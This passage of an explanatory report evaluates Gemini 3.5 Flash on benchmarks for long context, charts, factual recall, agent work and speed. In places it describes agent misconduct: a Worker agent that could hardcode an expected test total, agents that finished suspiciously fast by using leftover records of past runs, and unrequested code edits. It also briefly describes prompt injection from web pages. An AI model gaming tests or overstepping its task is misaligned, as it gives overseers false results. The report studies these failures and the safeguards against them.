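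At one million tokens, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 26.3%, no better than 3.5 Flash, so its advantage on shorter prompts had disappeared. Google gives no scores for other companies' models because, it says, the million-token version of the test didn't fit into their context windows.

The size of a context window therefore limits how much the model accepts, but is a poor guide to how well the model can use it. A lawyer could have loaded a million tokens of contract drafts into 3.5 Flash, but should not have trusted it to report what the sixth version of a clause said. But MRCR is deliberately hard. A single distinctive fact, such as the only mention of a particular company, is easier to find than one of eight near-duplicates, and the score doesn't show how often the model would have missed such a fact.

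3.5 Flash did better on more ordinary documents. In AA-LCR, a test by Artificial Analysis, models answer questions by combining information from documents of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. 3.5 Flash scored 69.3% at launch, according to the technology site Dataconomy, which republished the firm's data. That is a decent result, but nearly a third of the answers were wrong with inputs no longer than a tenth of the model's context window.

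### Charts, diagrams and floor plans

Google claimed in its launch post that 3.5 Flash was "leading in multimodal understanding" and cited its score of 84.2% on CharXiv Reasoning, a test that uses charts from scientific papers. A typical question requires the model to compare several curves or read a trend off an axis, then draw a conclusion not stated in the chart.

The usual version of the benchmark has 1,000 reasoning questions, so 3.5 Flash's lead over GPT-5.5, which scored 84.1%, is one question. Its lead over 3.1 Pro is about nine questions. Both leads could easily be due to chance, though Google ran GPT-5.5 itself, so that comparison at least doesn't mix different companies' set-ups. Opus 4.7 was only 2.1 points behind. The four models were about equally good at reading charts, so Google chose a weak example to support its claim.

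MMMU-Pro has 1,730 multiple-choice questions about images such as medical scans, circuit diagrams and sheet music, drawn from 30 academic disciplines. Each question has ten options, so blind guessing would score about 10%. Google averaged the scores from two settings, one with the question as text beside the image and one with the question inside the image itself.

3.5 Flash scored 83.6%, 3.1 points above 3.1 Pro and 2.4 above GPT-5.5. Its lead over 3.1 Pro is more than twice the standard error of the difference, and its lead over GPT-5.5 is slightly less than twice. Artificial Analysis ran the test separately before launch and measured 84% for 3.5 Flash, the highest score it had recorded, and 82% for 3.1 Pro. Opus 4.7 was well behind at 75.2%. Google's claim to lead on academic images was fair in May 2026, though the margin over its closest competitor was small.

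Blueprint-Bench 2 tests spatial reasoning. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, created the original Blueprint-Bench, in which a model has to draw an apartment's floor plan from photographs taken inside it. The model must recognise the same doorway from two sides, work out which rooms connect, and judge their relative sizes. The second version tests models as agents.

3.5 Flash scored 33.6%, ahead of 3.1 Pro (26.5%) and Opus 4.7 (24.5%) but behind GPT-5.5 (36.2%). Gemini 3 Flash's score of 0.0% may not mean it failed completely, because Google converted the leaderboard's results to a scale from 0 to 100 and doesn't say what level of performance counts as zero. 3.5 Flash is still a real improvement over it, and the low scores suggest that the task remained difficult for every model.

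According to Artificial Analysis, 3.5 Flash accepted sound and video, whereas Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 accepted images but not video or speech. This was one of the model's clearest practical advantages, but none of the tests above uses sound or video, and Google's table has no score for either.

### How AA-Omniscience scores facts

Most knowledge tests count only right answers, so a model that doesn't know the answer may as well guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test designed for Artificial Analysis, penalizes wrong guesses. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, health, law, software, science and the humanities. An automated agent wrote them from authoritative sources and filtered out those that were ambiguous or too easy. Models take the test without search or other tools and are told to answer only if they are confident.

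In one question, the model must give the energy content of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. "25" is partly correct because it is accurate but not precise enough, "28.0" is incorrect, and a statement of uncertainty counts as not attempted.

The index gives one point for a right answer, takes one away for a wrong answer, and gives nothing for a partly correct answer or a refusal:

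Index = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

If a model has a probability *q* of being right, it scores an average of *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 points by answering. Guessing therefore raises its expected score only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in November 2025.

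The hallucination rate leaves out the questions that the model got right:

Hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

*Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* reports that 3.5 Flash scored 23 on the AA-Omniscience index in May 2026, compared with 33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 26 for Opus 4.7. A snapshot of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard from shortly before the launch shows the same scores for 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7, and 20 for GPT-5.5. The firm's launch-day post puts 3.5 Flash's index 11 points above Gemini 3 Flash's and its hallucination rate at 61%, which is 31 points lower.

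The figure of 23 also fits Artificial Analysis' other numbers. In another of its snapshots, Gemini 3 Flash answered 54% of the questions correctly. If it guessed wrongly on 92% of the rest, its index was about 12, and adding 11 gives 23.

### Why 61% doesn't mean that 61% of answers were wrong

An index of 23 and a hallucination rate of 61% together imply that, of every 100 questions on the test, 3.5 Flash answered about 52 correctly and 29 wrongly, and declined or half-answered about 19. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the roughly 48 questions it didn't get right, while wrong answers make up about 29% of all the questions.

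The same arithmetic gives approximate results for the other models:

| Per 100 questions (first half of 2026) | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Index | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54 | 42 | 4 | 12 | 92% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52 | 29 | 19 | 23 | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 22 | 23 | 33 | About 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 20 | About 86% |

Other sources give some support to the estimate for 3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis (2025) implies a rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, and The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that 3.1 Pro's rate was 38 points lower, which would put it at 50%.

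Gemini 3.5 Flash answered slightly fewer questions correctly than Gemini 3 Flash, but its index rose because it declined to answer much more often when it did not have the answer. This is still an improvement for users, since declining to answer is usually less harmful than a confident mistake.

Even 29% would be too high as an estimate of everyday errors. Jackson and colleagues chose questions that only an expert would be likely to answer, and most people ask easier ones. In AI Mode, the model could also draw on Google Search, but a model's own knowledge still matters when it can search. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of a question about "MCP" in software. A model that doesn't recognise the Model Context Protocol might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and get useless results.

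### Google's later models

Google's newer models guess far less. In late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed a 4% hallucination rate for both Gemini 4 Carbon (medium thinking) and Gemini 4 Argon (high thinking). When these models didn't answer correctly, they nearly always declined or gave a partly correct answer.

The 4% and the 61% come from different sets of questions. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, corrected others and added new ones, for a total of 3,000. It also changed the model that marks the answers. The firm warns against direct comparison, but these changes seem very unlikely to account for most of the 57-point difference.

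A model's hallucination rate doesn't show how much it knows. A later snapshot of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* shows that the lowest rate on the original questions in September 2026 was 1%, from a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best overall score on the new questions, with 79% right and a net score of 67. It therefore got about 12% wrong, which is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right. That made its hallucination rate high, close to 3.5 Flash's, although it gave less than half as many wrong answers per hundred questions.

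### Was the model too small to know enough?

A plausible explanation for 3.5 Flash's losses to 3.1 Pro is that smaller models hold less knowledge. A model stores what it learned in its parameters, so one with fewer parameters should have less room for obscure facts. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis found that larger models tended to get more AA-Omniscience questions right, and the very large Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek R1 got more right than smaller models.

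The evidence for this particular model is much weaker. Google hasn't disclosed either model's size, but outsiders can compare their factual recall, which differed by only about three points (52% against 55%). With 6,000 questions, that gap is probably real, but it explains only three of the ten points between the models on the index. The other seven come from 3.5 Flash guessing more often.

Gemini 3 Flash fits the theory even less well. When Artificial Analysis tested it in December 2025, it had the highest accuracy of any model the firm had tried, including Gemini 3 Pro. Later figures put its accuracy at 54%, slightly below Gemini 3 Pro's 56%. If the Flash models really were much smaller than the Pro models, their size reduced their factual knowledge very little. But they may not have been much smaller in total, since a mixture-of-experts model can be cheap to run and still have many parameters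 in which to store facts.

Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the other losses well either. ARC-AGI-2 requires hardly any knowledge, and MRCR prompts contain everything the model needs. Humanity's Last Exam depends on obscure facts, so a small deficit in knowledge may have contributed there. But 3.5 Flash scored 6.5 points higher on that test than Gemini 3 Flash without getting more AA-Omniscience questions right, which suggests that reasoning matters at least as much. It's more likely that 3.1 Pro reasoned somewhat better and judged the limits of its knowledge better, which may or may not be related to size.

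### The Intelligence Index: 55 in May, 50 in July

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines many of these tests into one score. At launch, 3.5 Flash scored 55 at the high thinking level, nine points more than Gemini 3 Flash and three more than Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 57 in February, according to The Decoder. By 21 July 2026, Artificial Analysis listed 3.5 Flash's score as 50.

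Gemini 3.5 Flash's score fell because the index changed, not because the model got worse. On 16 June, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1 of the index, which has harder tests and gives more weight to agent work. The same change lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score much further, from 57 to 46.

Scores fell because the tests changed. Artificial Analysis dropped IFBench, a test of following instructions on which 3.5 Flash had scored 76.3%. It also replaced a simulated telecoms help desk, where the model had scored 95.3%, with a much harder banking version, on which Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored only 16.5% in July. The banking test made up 14% of the new index, so every ten points a model lost in the switch would take 1.4 points off its total.

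The new version of the index also reversed the order of the two Gemini models, moving 3.5 Flash from two points behind 3.1 Pro to four points ahead. According to Artificial Analysis, agent tests rose from 25% to 34% of the index, and 3.5 Flash had its biggest advantage in agent work. The overall ranking of the two models depended on how much weight that work received.

The thinking level made a larger difference than the choice between them. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.5 Flash vs Qwen3.5 122B A10B* lists 3.5 Flash at 52 on high, 47 on medium and 36 on minimal under version 4.1.1, which was introduced in August with updated marking. Developers who kept the default medium level therefore had a model that scored about five points below the headline score and roughly level with 3.1 Pro.

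## Can it carry out tasks that take hours or days?

Google claimed that 3.5 Flash could help developers finish days of work, and auditors weeks of work, in "a fraction of the time", but it gave no measurement to support this. In its launch post, Google also said the model could reliably carry out multi-step jobs with subagents and "under supervision". It didn't say how long any of these jobs took with the model, or how much work was left for the supervisor.

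Long jobs are difficult for agents because errors build up. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects its mistakes will finish a ten-step job correctly about 90% of the time, but a 300-step job only about 5% of the time. Real agents correct some of their mistakes, so success on a long job depends heavily on how well the model and the harness detect and fix errors.

### How a long job ran in Antigravity

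Google released Antigravity 2.0 on the same day as the model. According to Google's *Building the agentic future* (2026), it could run several agents at once, create subagents as needed and start tasks on a schedule. *Google Antigravity Built an OS (and more)* (Google, 2026) describes Google's most elaborate set-up, a team of agents with fixed roles. Each agent was 3.5 Flash with different instructions.

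Suppose the online shop with the faulty monthly report now wants a completely new reporting system. The job would go roughly like this:

1. The developer types the request. An agent called the Sentinel turns it into a clear statement of what the developer wants and starts a second agent, the Orchestrator.
2. The Orchestrator splits the job into milestones, such as importing old orders, calculating totals and drawing charts. It hands out work and combines reports, but never writes code.
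3. An Explorer reads the requirements and the logs of any earlier attempts, then writes a plan for the milestone.
4. A Worker writes the code, builds it and runs the tests.
5. A Reviewer looks for design errors and unusual cases that the Worker missed. A Critic tries to break the code, perhaps with an order placed at midnight on the last day of the month.
6. If they find a fault, the Orchestrator can start another round, with the logs of the failed attempt to learn from.
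7. When the Orchestrator considers every milestone finished, an Auditor inspects the code for signs of cheating. Only then does the Sentinel tell the developer that the job is done.

The Auditor is there because when a task is too hard for a model, it may write code that only looks finished. For example, if a test expects a monthly total of $41,300, the Worker could pass it by making the program print that number whatever the orders were, which would make the report useless.

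Google also had to deal with full context windows. The Orchestrator counted the subagents it had started and, at a set limit, saved its full state to files, started a replacement and shut down. The replacement read the files and continued the work. This suited 3.5 Flash, which had poor recall in very long prompts. To catch stuck agents, a scheduled task checked whether each one had recently updated its progress file, and the Sentinel restarted any that hadn't.

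The Worker, the Reviewer and the Auditor were all the same model, which is an obvious weakness. A Reviewer with fresh instructions will catch careless mistakes, but it may well share the Worker's misunderstandings.

*Introducing Managed Agents in the Gemini API* (Çevik and Schmid) announced a simpler option for developers, also available in preview for the launch. With Managed Agents, one request to Google started an agent on 3.5 Flash in an isolated Linux environment. The developer could return to the same environment later and find the files as the agent had left them.

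### AlphaZero in six hours

Google said that in one launch demonstration, two agents running on 3.5 Flash read the AlphaZero paper and coded "a fully playable game in six hours". AlphaZero is a program DeepMind introduced in 2017 that taught itself chess, shogi and Go.

AlphaZero starts with the rules of a game and an untrained neural network. Given a position, the network outputs promising moves and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses these to look ahead and usually finds a better move than the network would alone. The program plays many games against itself this way, then trains the network to predict both the moves the search selected and the eventual winner. The improved network plays the next batch of games.

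To reproduce this, the agents wrote working code for the rules, network, search, self-play and training. They used JAX and Flax, two Google software libraries for neural networks, and trained the network on clusters of Google's AI chips. They then built an app that let a person play against the trained network. The training code worked for small trials on one machine and for heavier training on a nine-by-nine board, a size that would fit shogi or a beginner's version of Go.

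This is hard to build, partly because mistakes are hard to see. If the code mixes up which player's point of view the network's estimate is from, the program runs without crashing but never learns to play well. An agent has to notice that the training isn't working without an error message to alert it.

Google didn't publish how well the program played. A rating, or results against a known opponent, would have shown whether the agents had reproduced AlphaZero or only its structure. "Fully playable" is a much lower standard than the "mastery" Google said it was after. Google also didn't say what each of the two agents did, whether the six hours included training, or what "minimal human input" involved.

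### What a demonstration leaves out

In Google's most ambitious demonstration, 3.5 Flash built an operating system that could run FreeDoom, a free version of the 1993 game Doom. Google reported that the run used 93 subagents, 15,314 calls to the model and more than 2.6 billion tokens, most of which were not new input. The run would have cost $916.92 at the API's prices. Google said that Gemini 3.1 Pro couldn't do the job.

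Google called the operating system "barebones", while The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash doesn't just write code, it builds entire operating systems* (2026) described it as a full operating system and not a toy. The system lacked floating-point arithmetic, complex multi-threading and sandboxing, among other things. Google also acknowledged that building a basic operating system is a common undergraduate project with many public examples, which makes it hard to tell how much the model worked out and how much it reproduced from its training data. The same doubt applies to AlphaZero, since programmers had published open-source versions years earlier.

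The demonstration still shows that the model and harness could keep a large project coherent at least once, but not how often they could do so. If a team of agents succeeds 10% of the time, a company that tries ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success to present.

In an earlier attempt, the agents got the whole system to build for the first time, but they finished suspiciously quickly. Google found that they had been using records of past runs that its staff had forgotten to clear, so it added safeguards against cheating and ran the job again. Google disclosed this but didn't say how many runs failed, and the $916.92 covers only the one that worked.

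The person who asked for the operating system wrote a single prompt, but Google's engineers had already written many thousands of lines of reusable instructions for the agent team. Google offered the same team as a research preview to subscribers on its $200-a-month plan, and warned them that a couple of tasks, or even part of one, could use up their weekly allowance.

It is also unclear how much supervision the model needs. In the launch post, Google promises reliable work under supervision, whereas the Antigravity team was excited about agents that a developer can start and leave alone. Google told The Next Web that the model could run for several hours and would pause for user input when it reached a decision that needed a person or the limit of its permissions. A developer who has to respond five times in an afternoon still saves a lot of time, but makes some of the decisions in the task.

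The agent-team approach had promise. By 31 August 2026, Google (2026) had used a later version of the team with Gemini 3.7 Flash to solve seven open problems in mathematics and computer science, in runs that could last hours or days. That is a far better result than a basic operating system, but it came from a newer model.

### What the customers were doing

The launch post names six companies that were working with the model. Google's wording puts them at different stages:

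| Company | Work given to 3.5 Flash | Stage in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Macquarie Bank | Reading documents of over 100 pages to speed up the sign-up of customers | Pilot |
| Salesforce | Running several subagents in Agentforce, its platform for business agents | Integration under way |
| Xero | Administrative jobs lasting weeks, such as gathering supplier details for US tax forms | Deployment under way |
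| Shopify | Forecasting merchants' growth with parallel subagents | In use |
| Ramp | Reading complex invoices and comparing them with past ones | Apparently in use |
| Databricks | Finding the causes of data problems and proposing fixes | In use |

None of the six reports includes a measured result. Shopify's forecasts are "more accurate", but Google gave no error rate before or after, and The Next Web also noted the lack of figures. The reports are reasonable evidence that large companies thought the model worth trying, but not that it saved anyone weeks.

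Xero's example comes closest to the claim about auditors, because its agents handled jobs that used to last several weeks. But a job can last weeks without requiring weeks of work. A small business that needs tax details from its suppliers spends most of that time waiting for replies. An agent could help by sending prompt reminders, which doesn't require a long chain of difficult reasoning.

### No time horizon from METR

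METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks a model can complete by how long they take people. It uses over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them while it records their times. It then has the model try each task several times and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%.

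METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that a time horizon isn't the length of time a model can run on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The length of the six-hour AlphaZero run is therefore a poor guide to the time horizon by itself, because a person might have needed days for the same work, and an agent can also spend six hours without making progress.

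METR also excludes work that splits into independent pieces, so it counts collecting tax details from 200 suppliers as one short task done 200 times.

METR does not appear to have published a time horizon for 3.5 Flash. It added Gemini 3.1 Pro to its list in April 2026, but it doesn't test every model. A result might not have settled Google's claim, because in May 2026 METR considered its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, or two working days.

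### What the long-task tests found

Several other tests give a better idea of what 3.5 Flash could do without help. Its results varied across the different kinds of work they measure.

| Test (results from May to October 2026) | Kind of work | 3.5 Flash | 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Adding features to real software | 37% | 12% | 67% | 49% |
| MLE-Bench | Building machine-learning models | 49.7% | No score | No score | 63.9% |
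| APEX-Agents-AA | Banking, consulting and legal work | 47.1% | No score | 37.7% | No score |
| CEO-Bench | Running a simulated company | $75,126 | No score | $33,260 | No score |
| CLASHarness, high thinking | Resolving conflicts between agents | 3.0% | 12.0% | No score | 18.5% |

**DeepSWE** comes from the data company Datacurve. It has 113 tasks from 91 open-source projects, according to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results. One task is to add functions that compare, patch and merge files in XML, a common format for structured data. Datacurve's engineers wrote the tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the public projects, so a model couldn't have memorised them. The agent works without internet access, and hand-written tests check whether the finished software behaves correctly. Each model attempts every task four times.

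The instructions are about half as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, but the solutions need 5.5 times as much code. If that multiple is relative to SWE-Bench Pro's average of 107 lines, the solutions average nearly 600 lines per task.

3.5 Flash scored 37% on Datacurve's leaderboard of 20 June, which theanonymousone (2026) posted as *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models*. That was three times 3.1 Pro's score, and the 25-point lead is more than four times its standard error. The two models had tied on SWE-Bench Pro. The DeepSWE result is strong evidence that 3.5 Flash was the better coder on longer jobs, but Datacurve released the test too late for Google to include it in the launch post.

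3.5 Flash's result was mediocre compared with those of other companies' models. Working unattended, it solved a little over a third of the tasks, while GPT-5.5 solved 67% and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 59%. GPT-5.5 cost almost the same per task on average ($7.23, compared with $7.34 for 3.5 Flash) but wrote 46,000 tokens per task to 3.5 Flash's 276,000.

3.5 Flash scored lower on an earlier version of the test. In late May, VentureBeat (2026) reported 28% for 3.5 Flash and 70% for GPT-5.5. Datacurve then started grading the code in a clean environment, repaired outdated dependencies and removed unreliable tests, according to its *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026). It found that scores changed little overall, so 3.5 Flash's nine-point rise is unusual. The faults in the first version may have lowered its score more than most, or the two runs may have used different thinking levels.

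The 49% for its successor comes from Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber*, published in July. The 12-point gain is a little less than twice its standard error, so it is probably real. Google's models have kept improving on this test since, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* reports that the model outscores most larger frontier models.

**MLE-Bench**, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where data scientists compete to make the most accurate predictions. The agent has to prepare the data, choose and train a model, and submit its predictions. The usual score is the share of competitions in which the submission would have won a medal. Google reported 49.7% for 3.5 Flash and 63.9% for 3.6 Flash, but didn't publish the harness or time limit with the scores. Both can greatly affect the results, since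 an agent with more time can train more models, so the scores are mainly useful for comparing Google's two models.

The model's best result was on **APEX-Agents-AA**, Artificial Analysis' version of Mercor's test of long professional tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. According to *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*, 3.5 Flash completed 47.1% of the tasks at the first attempt in May 2026, over nine percentage points more than second-placed GPT-5.5. Mercor also ranked it first. This fits its strong results on financial research and on requests that need many tools. It still failed more than half the tasks, so a bank would have needed someone to check every answer.

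### 500 days as a chief executive

The longest test covers 500 simulated days. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gives each model a fictional software company with no customers and $1 million in cash. The model sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large customers. It has to use sales records and social media to work out what customers want, and the effects of many decisions appear weeks later. The simulation ends early if the company runs out of money.

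At the start of each simulated week, the harness clears the model's context except for its basic instructions and a file of notes the model has written. If the model raises a price and doesn't record why, the reason will be missing from its context the following week.

3.5 Flash was one of only three models out of sixteen that kept their companies out of bankruptcy in all three runs. Gemini 3 Flash's company went bankrupt every time, after 137 days on average. But even 3.5 Flash's best run lost more than 92% of the starting cash, ending with $75,126.

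Most other models did no better. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished slightly below 3.5 Flash in their best runs, and only three models ever made a profit. But a simple program with fixed prices and a few rules, whose settings Chen and colleagues had tuned, ended with $15.8 million. In May and June 2026, 3.5 Flash could keep going for a very long time without necessarily making steady progress.

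### Loops and unwanted edits

When Google released 3.6 Flash in July, it said the new model made fewer unwanted code edits and had fewer execution loops. Unwanted edits and loops are common complaints about coding agents.

An unwanted edit is a change that nobody asked for. In the shop's first bug, the correct fix was to change one date comparison. An agent might make that fix but also rename several functions, rewrite the comments and try to improve the code that calculates tax. Even if all of it works, the developer has to read and approve a much larger change. One of the extra edits may also cause a fault that the tests don't cover.

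In an execution loop, the agent repeats an action without learning anything from it, and the developer pays for each attempt. It might run a failing test, make a small change that doesn't address the cause, and keep repeating this until it reaches a time or step limit.

Google supported its statement with the two DeepSWE scores, which are only indirect evidence. DeepSWE counts a timeout as a failure, so a model that loops less should score higher. But its checks test the software's behavior, so an agent could unnecessarily rename many of a project's functions and still pass. Google didn't publish a count of either problem.

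Stronger evidence about loops comes from *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on 600 tasks where they receive bad information from other agents. The research team includes several Google researchers. In one type of conflict, a subagent reports that a software update has gone well, but its information is out of date and a dashboard shows that the system is failing. The main agent has to check the dashboard, disregard the report and undo the update. It has 20 steps to do this, about twice as many as a typical reference solution needs.

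At high thinking, 3.5 Flash ran out of steps on 89.2% of the tasks, mostly because it kept making the same tool calls. Claude Opus 5 ran out of steps on 0.5% of them. Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 3.0% of the tasks, the lowest score of the fifteen models.

Gemini 3.5 Flash did worse at higher thinking levels. Its pass rate was 13.5% at low, 3.2% at medium and 3.0% at high, where reasoning took up about 90% of its tokens. Its score at low was about the same as 3.1 Pro's best score of 12.0%. 3.6 Flash scored between 18.5% and 20.2% at all three levels, which supports Google's statement that it had reduced the problem.

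A score of 3.0% is surprisingly low for a model that led several tests of tool use, and a poor fit with this harness may partly explain it. But the drop from low to medium thinking happened within the same harness. Google later recommended low thinking in Antigravity, citing the tokens saved, and this may also have helped developers avoid some loops.

The result also matters for the agent teams, because an Orchestrator never writes code and depends on its subagents' reports, so it needs to be good at spotting false ones. Google's Auditor and scheduled checks were sensible protection against real weaknesses in 3.5 Flash.

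### Computer use

Some long jobs involve software that an agent can't reach through code, such as a supplier's website with an order form. With computer use, the harness sends the model a screenshot, the model replies with an action such as a click or typed text, and the harness carries it out and sends the next screenshot. Filling in one form can easily take dozens of rounds.

Google had offered this tool on Gemini 3 Flash since January, but developers who relied on it could not switch to 3.5 Flash until 24 June, five weeks after the new model launched. Google's preview version supported browsers, phones and desktop computers. Developers could set rules about which actions were allowed, and the tool was designed to detect prompt injection, in which text on a web page tricks the model into following a stranger's instructions.

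Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 78.4% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of desktop computer use. That was high enough to make it useful, but not high enough to use it unsupervised for anything important. By July, Google's successor model had scored 83.0%.

### What Gemini Spark asked of the model

Gemini Spark, which Google announced with 3.5 Flash, is a personal agent built on the model and the Antigravity harness. Google gave it to a group of testers on 19 May. *9 demos of Gemini Omni and Gemini 3.5 in action* (Thompson, 2026) reports that by 29 May it was open to all US subscribers to AI Ultra, Google's most expensive plan. In one of Google's examples, Spark makes a list of nut-free snacks and adds them to a basket on Instacart, a grocery delivery service.

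Spark ran on Google's servers, so it kept working when the user's phone and laptop were off. It could read and write in Gmail, Docs and Calendar and connect to other companies' services. It could also watch for things such as apartment listings and changes in flight prices (Toback, 2026, *Google I/O 2026*).

This is a different kind of long task from building an operating system. Each step is easy, but the agent has to remember an instruction for days or weeks and recognise when it applies. It also has access to the user's accounts while it reads emails and web pages from strangers, any of which might contain a prompt injection. None of the tests above measures this combination, and Google didn't publish a success rate for Spark at launch.

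Google's main safeguard was to require the user's approval before any payment. That would stop a wrong purchase, such as a snack that contains nuts, if the user reads the list carefully. The approval step wouldn't help if Spark missed an apartment it should have noticed, because the user would probably never find out.

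## How fast and how expensive is it in practice?

Gemini 3.5 Flash produced text very quickly and cost far less per token than OpenAI's and Anthropic's flagship models. But it used a lot of tokens on agent work, so a finished job could take longer and cost more than expected from its speed and per-token price.

### Three measures of speed

Output speed is the number of tokens a model produces per second once it has started to answer. Time to first token is the wait before the answer starts, which for a reasoning model usually includes the thinking. Together they give the time to a finished answer:

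time to a finished answer = time to first token + answer length / output speed

Google stated in its launch post that "4 times faster" refers only to output speed. Chatbot users are more likely to notice the wait before a response starts, because even a slow model writes faster than they can read.

At launch, 3.5 Flash produced 284.2 tokens per second after a wait of 18.55 seconds, according to Artificial Analysis data republished by Dataconomy. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take about 20 seconds, over 90% of which is the initial wait. The median reasoning model at a similar price produced 63.7 tokens per second but started after 2.70 seconds, so it would finish the same answer in under 11 seconds. On these figures, 3.5 Flash would finish first only if the answer was longer than about 1,300 tokens, or roughly 1,000 words.

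That comparison probably overstates 3.5 Flash's delay relative to other models. Some models show their reasoning as they write it, and for those the 2.70 seconds may cover only the time to the first reasoning token, well before the answer. The 3.5 Flash figures also appear to come from the high thinking level, since the same data lists the model's Intelligence Index score at that level.

### Four times faster than which models?

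Google based its claim of a fourfold speed lead on an Artificial Analysis chart that plots intelligence against output speed. The version in *I/O 2026*, the edited keynote of Google's chief executive (Pichai, 2026), labels GPT-5.5 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting and Claude Opus 4.7 at "max". The text doesn't give their speeds. If 3.5 Flash ran at 289 tokens per second, a fourfold lead would put both models at about 72.

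The lead over models built for speed was much smaller. Artificial Analysis found 3.5 Flash about 70% faster than Gemini 3 Flash and two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 mini and the publicly downloadable gpt-oss-120b.

The speed figure of 289 comes from the newsletter *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026), which attributes it to Pichai's keynote. In the transcript, *Sundar Pichai Opening Remarks* (2026), Pichai gives only the ratio when he introduces the model, so the number may have been on a slide. The newsletter gets 3.1 Pro's price wrong, but its speed figure is close to what Artificial Analysis measured.

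Later readings were lower. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* gives 204 tokens per second in late May. Artificial Analysis' undated page *Gemini 3.5 Flash (high) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern* gives 219.1. It mentions Gemini 3.6 Flash, so it dates from 21 July or later.

| Date (2026) | Output speed, tokens per second | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 19 May | About 289 | Google's keynote, according to handyai |
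| 19 May | Over 280 | Artificial Analysis, high thinking |
| Late May | 204 | *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* |
| 21 July or later | 219.1 | Artificial Analysis, high thinking |

The same model's output speed can change over time because it depends partly on the provider's servers. Artificial Analysis notes that infrastructure changes, load balancing and software updates all affect it. The firm also had access before the release, when there were presumably few other users, which may have raised its first speed measurement.

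At 204 tokens per second, Gemini 3.5 Flash is 2.8 times as fast as rivals running at 72, and at 219 it is 3 times as fast. Google's claim was accurate on launch day, but "three times faster" would have been closer afterwards, assuming the rivals' speeds didn't change.

### The version said to be 12 times faster

Google also announced a faster version of 3.5 Flash for Antigravity. According to VentureBeat's *Google says Gemini 3.5 Flash can slash enterprise AI costs*, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told reporters that it was 12 times faster than other frontier models "with the same quality". With rivals at 72 tokens per second, that would be nearly 870 tokens per second.

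Neither Kavukcuoglu nor Pichai gave a speed in tokens per second or a test score for this version. The speeds in the table above don't apply to it, and developers who called the ordinary model through the Gemini API shouldn't have expected anything close to 870.

In the keynote, Pichai showed a Flash model running even faster, writing a small browser game at nearly 1,500 tokens per second, apparently on Google's new TPU 8i chip. But he described it as an upcoming model, so the demonstration isn't evidence of how fast 3.5 Flash runs.

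### How thinking delayed the answer

In *Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini Omni*, Batra (2026) timed several Google models the day after the launch, asking each for a 400-word essay on how neural networks learn. Each time comes from a single run over one internet connection, so small differences mean little.

| Model and thinking level (20 May 2026) | Time to first token | Time to finished essay |
|---|---|---|
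| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, default | 0.62 s | 2.00 s |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, minimal | 1.20 s | 2.95 s |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, medium | 5.65 s | 6.93 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default | 14.29 s | 16.25 s |

At its default thinking level, medium, 3.5 Flash spent over 80% of the time thinking before the first word appeared. In a separate run of the same request, it used 1,616 thinking tokens to write a 443-token essay. It generated about 211 tokens per second, including thinking, but the user received only 45 essay tokens per second.

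Gemini 3.5 Flash still finished in 9.77 seconds, compared with 28.45 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was 2.9 times as fast overall because it generated tokens 1.8 times as fast and used fewer thinking tokens than 3.1 Pro's 2,875.

More thinking didn't improve the result on an easy request. Batra asked 3.5 Flash for a short program that reads a grid of numbers in a spiral. The model took 1.99 seconds at the minimal thinking level, and 11.44 seconds and 2,192 thinking tokens at high. Both programs passed all six tests. Batra recommends minimal or low for chatbots and medium for problems that need reasoning, which seems sensible even though the data is thin.

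### What a token cost

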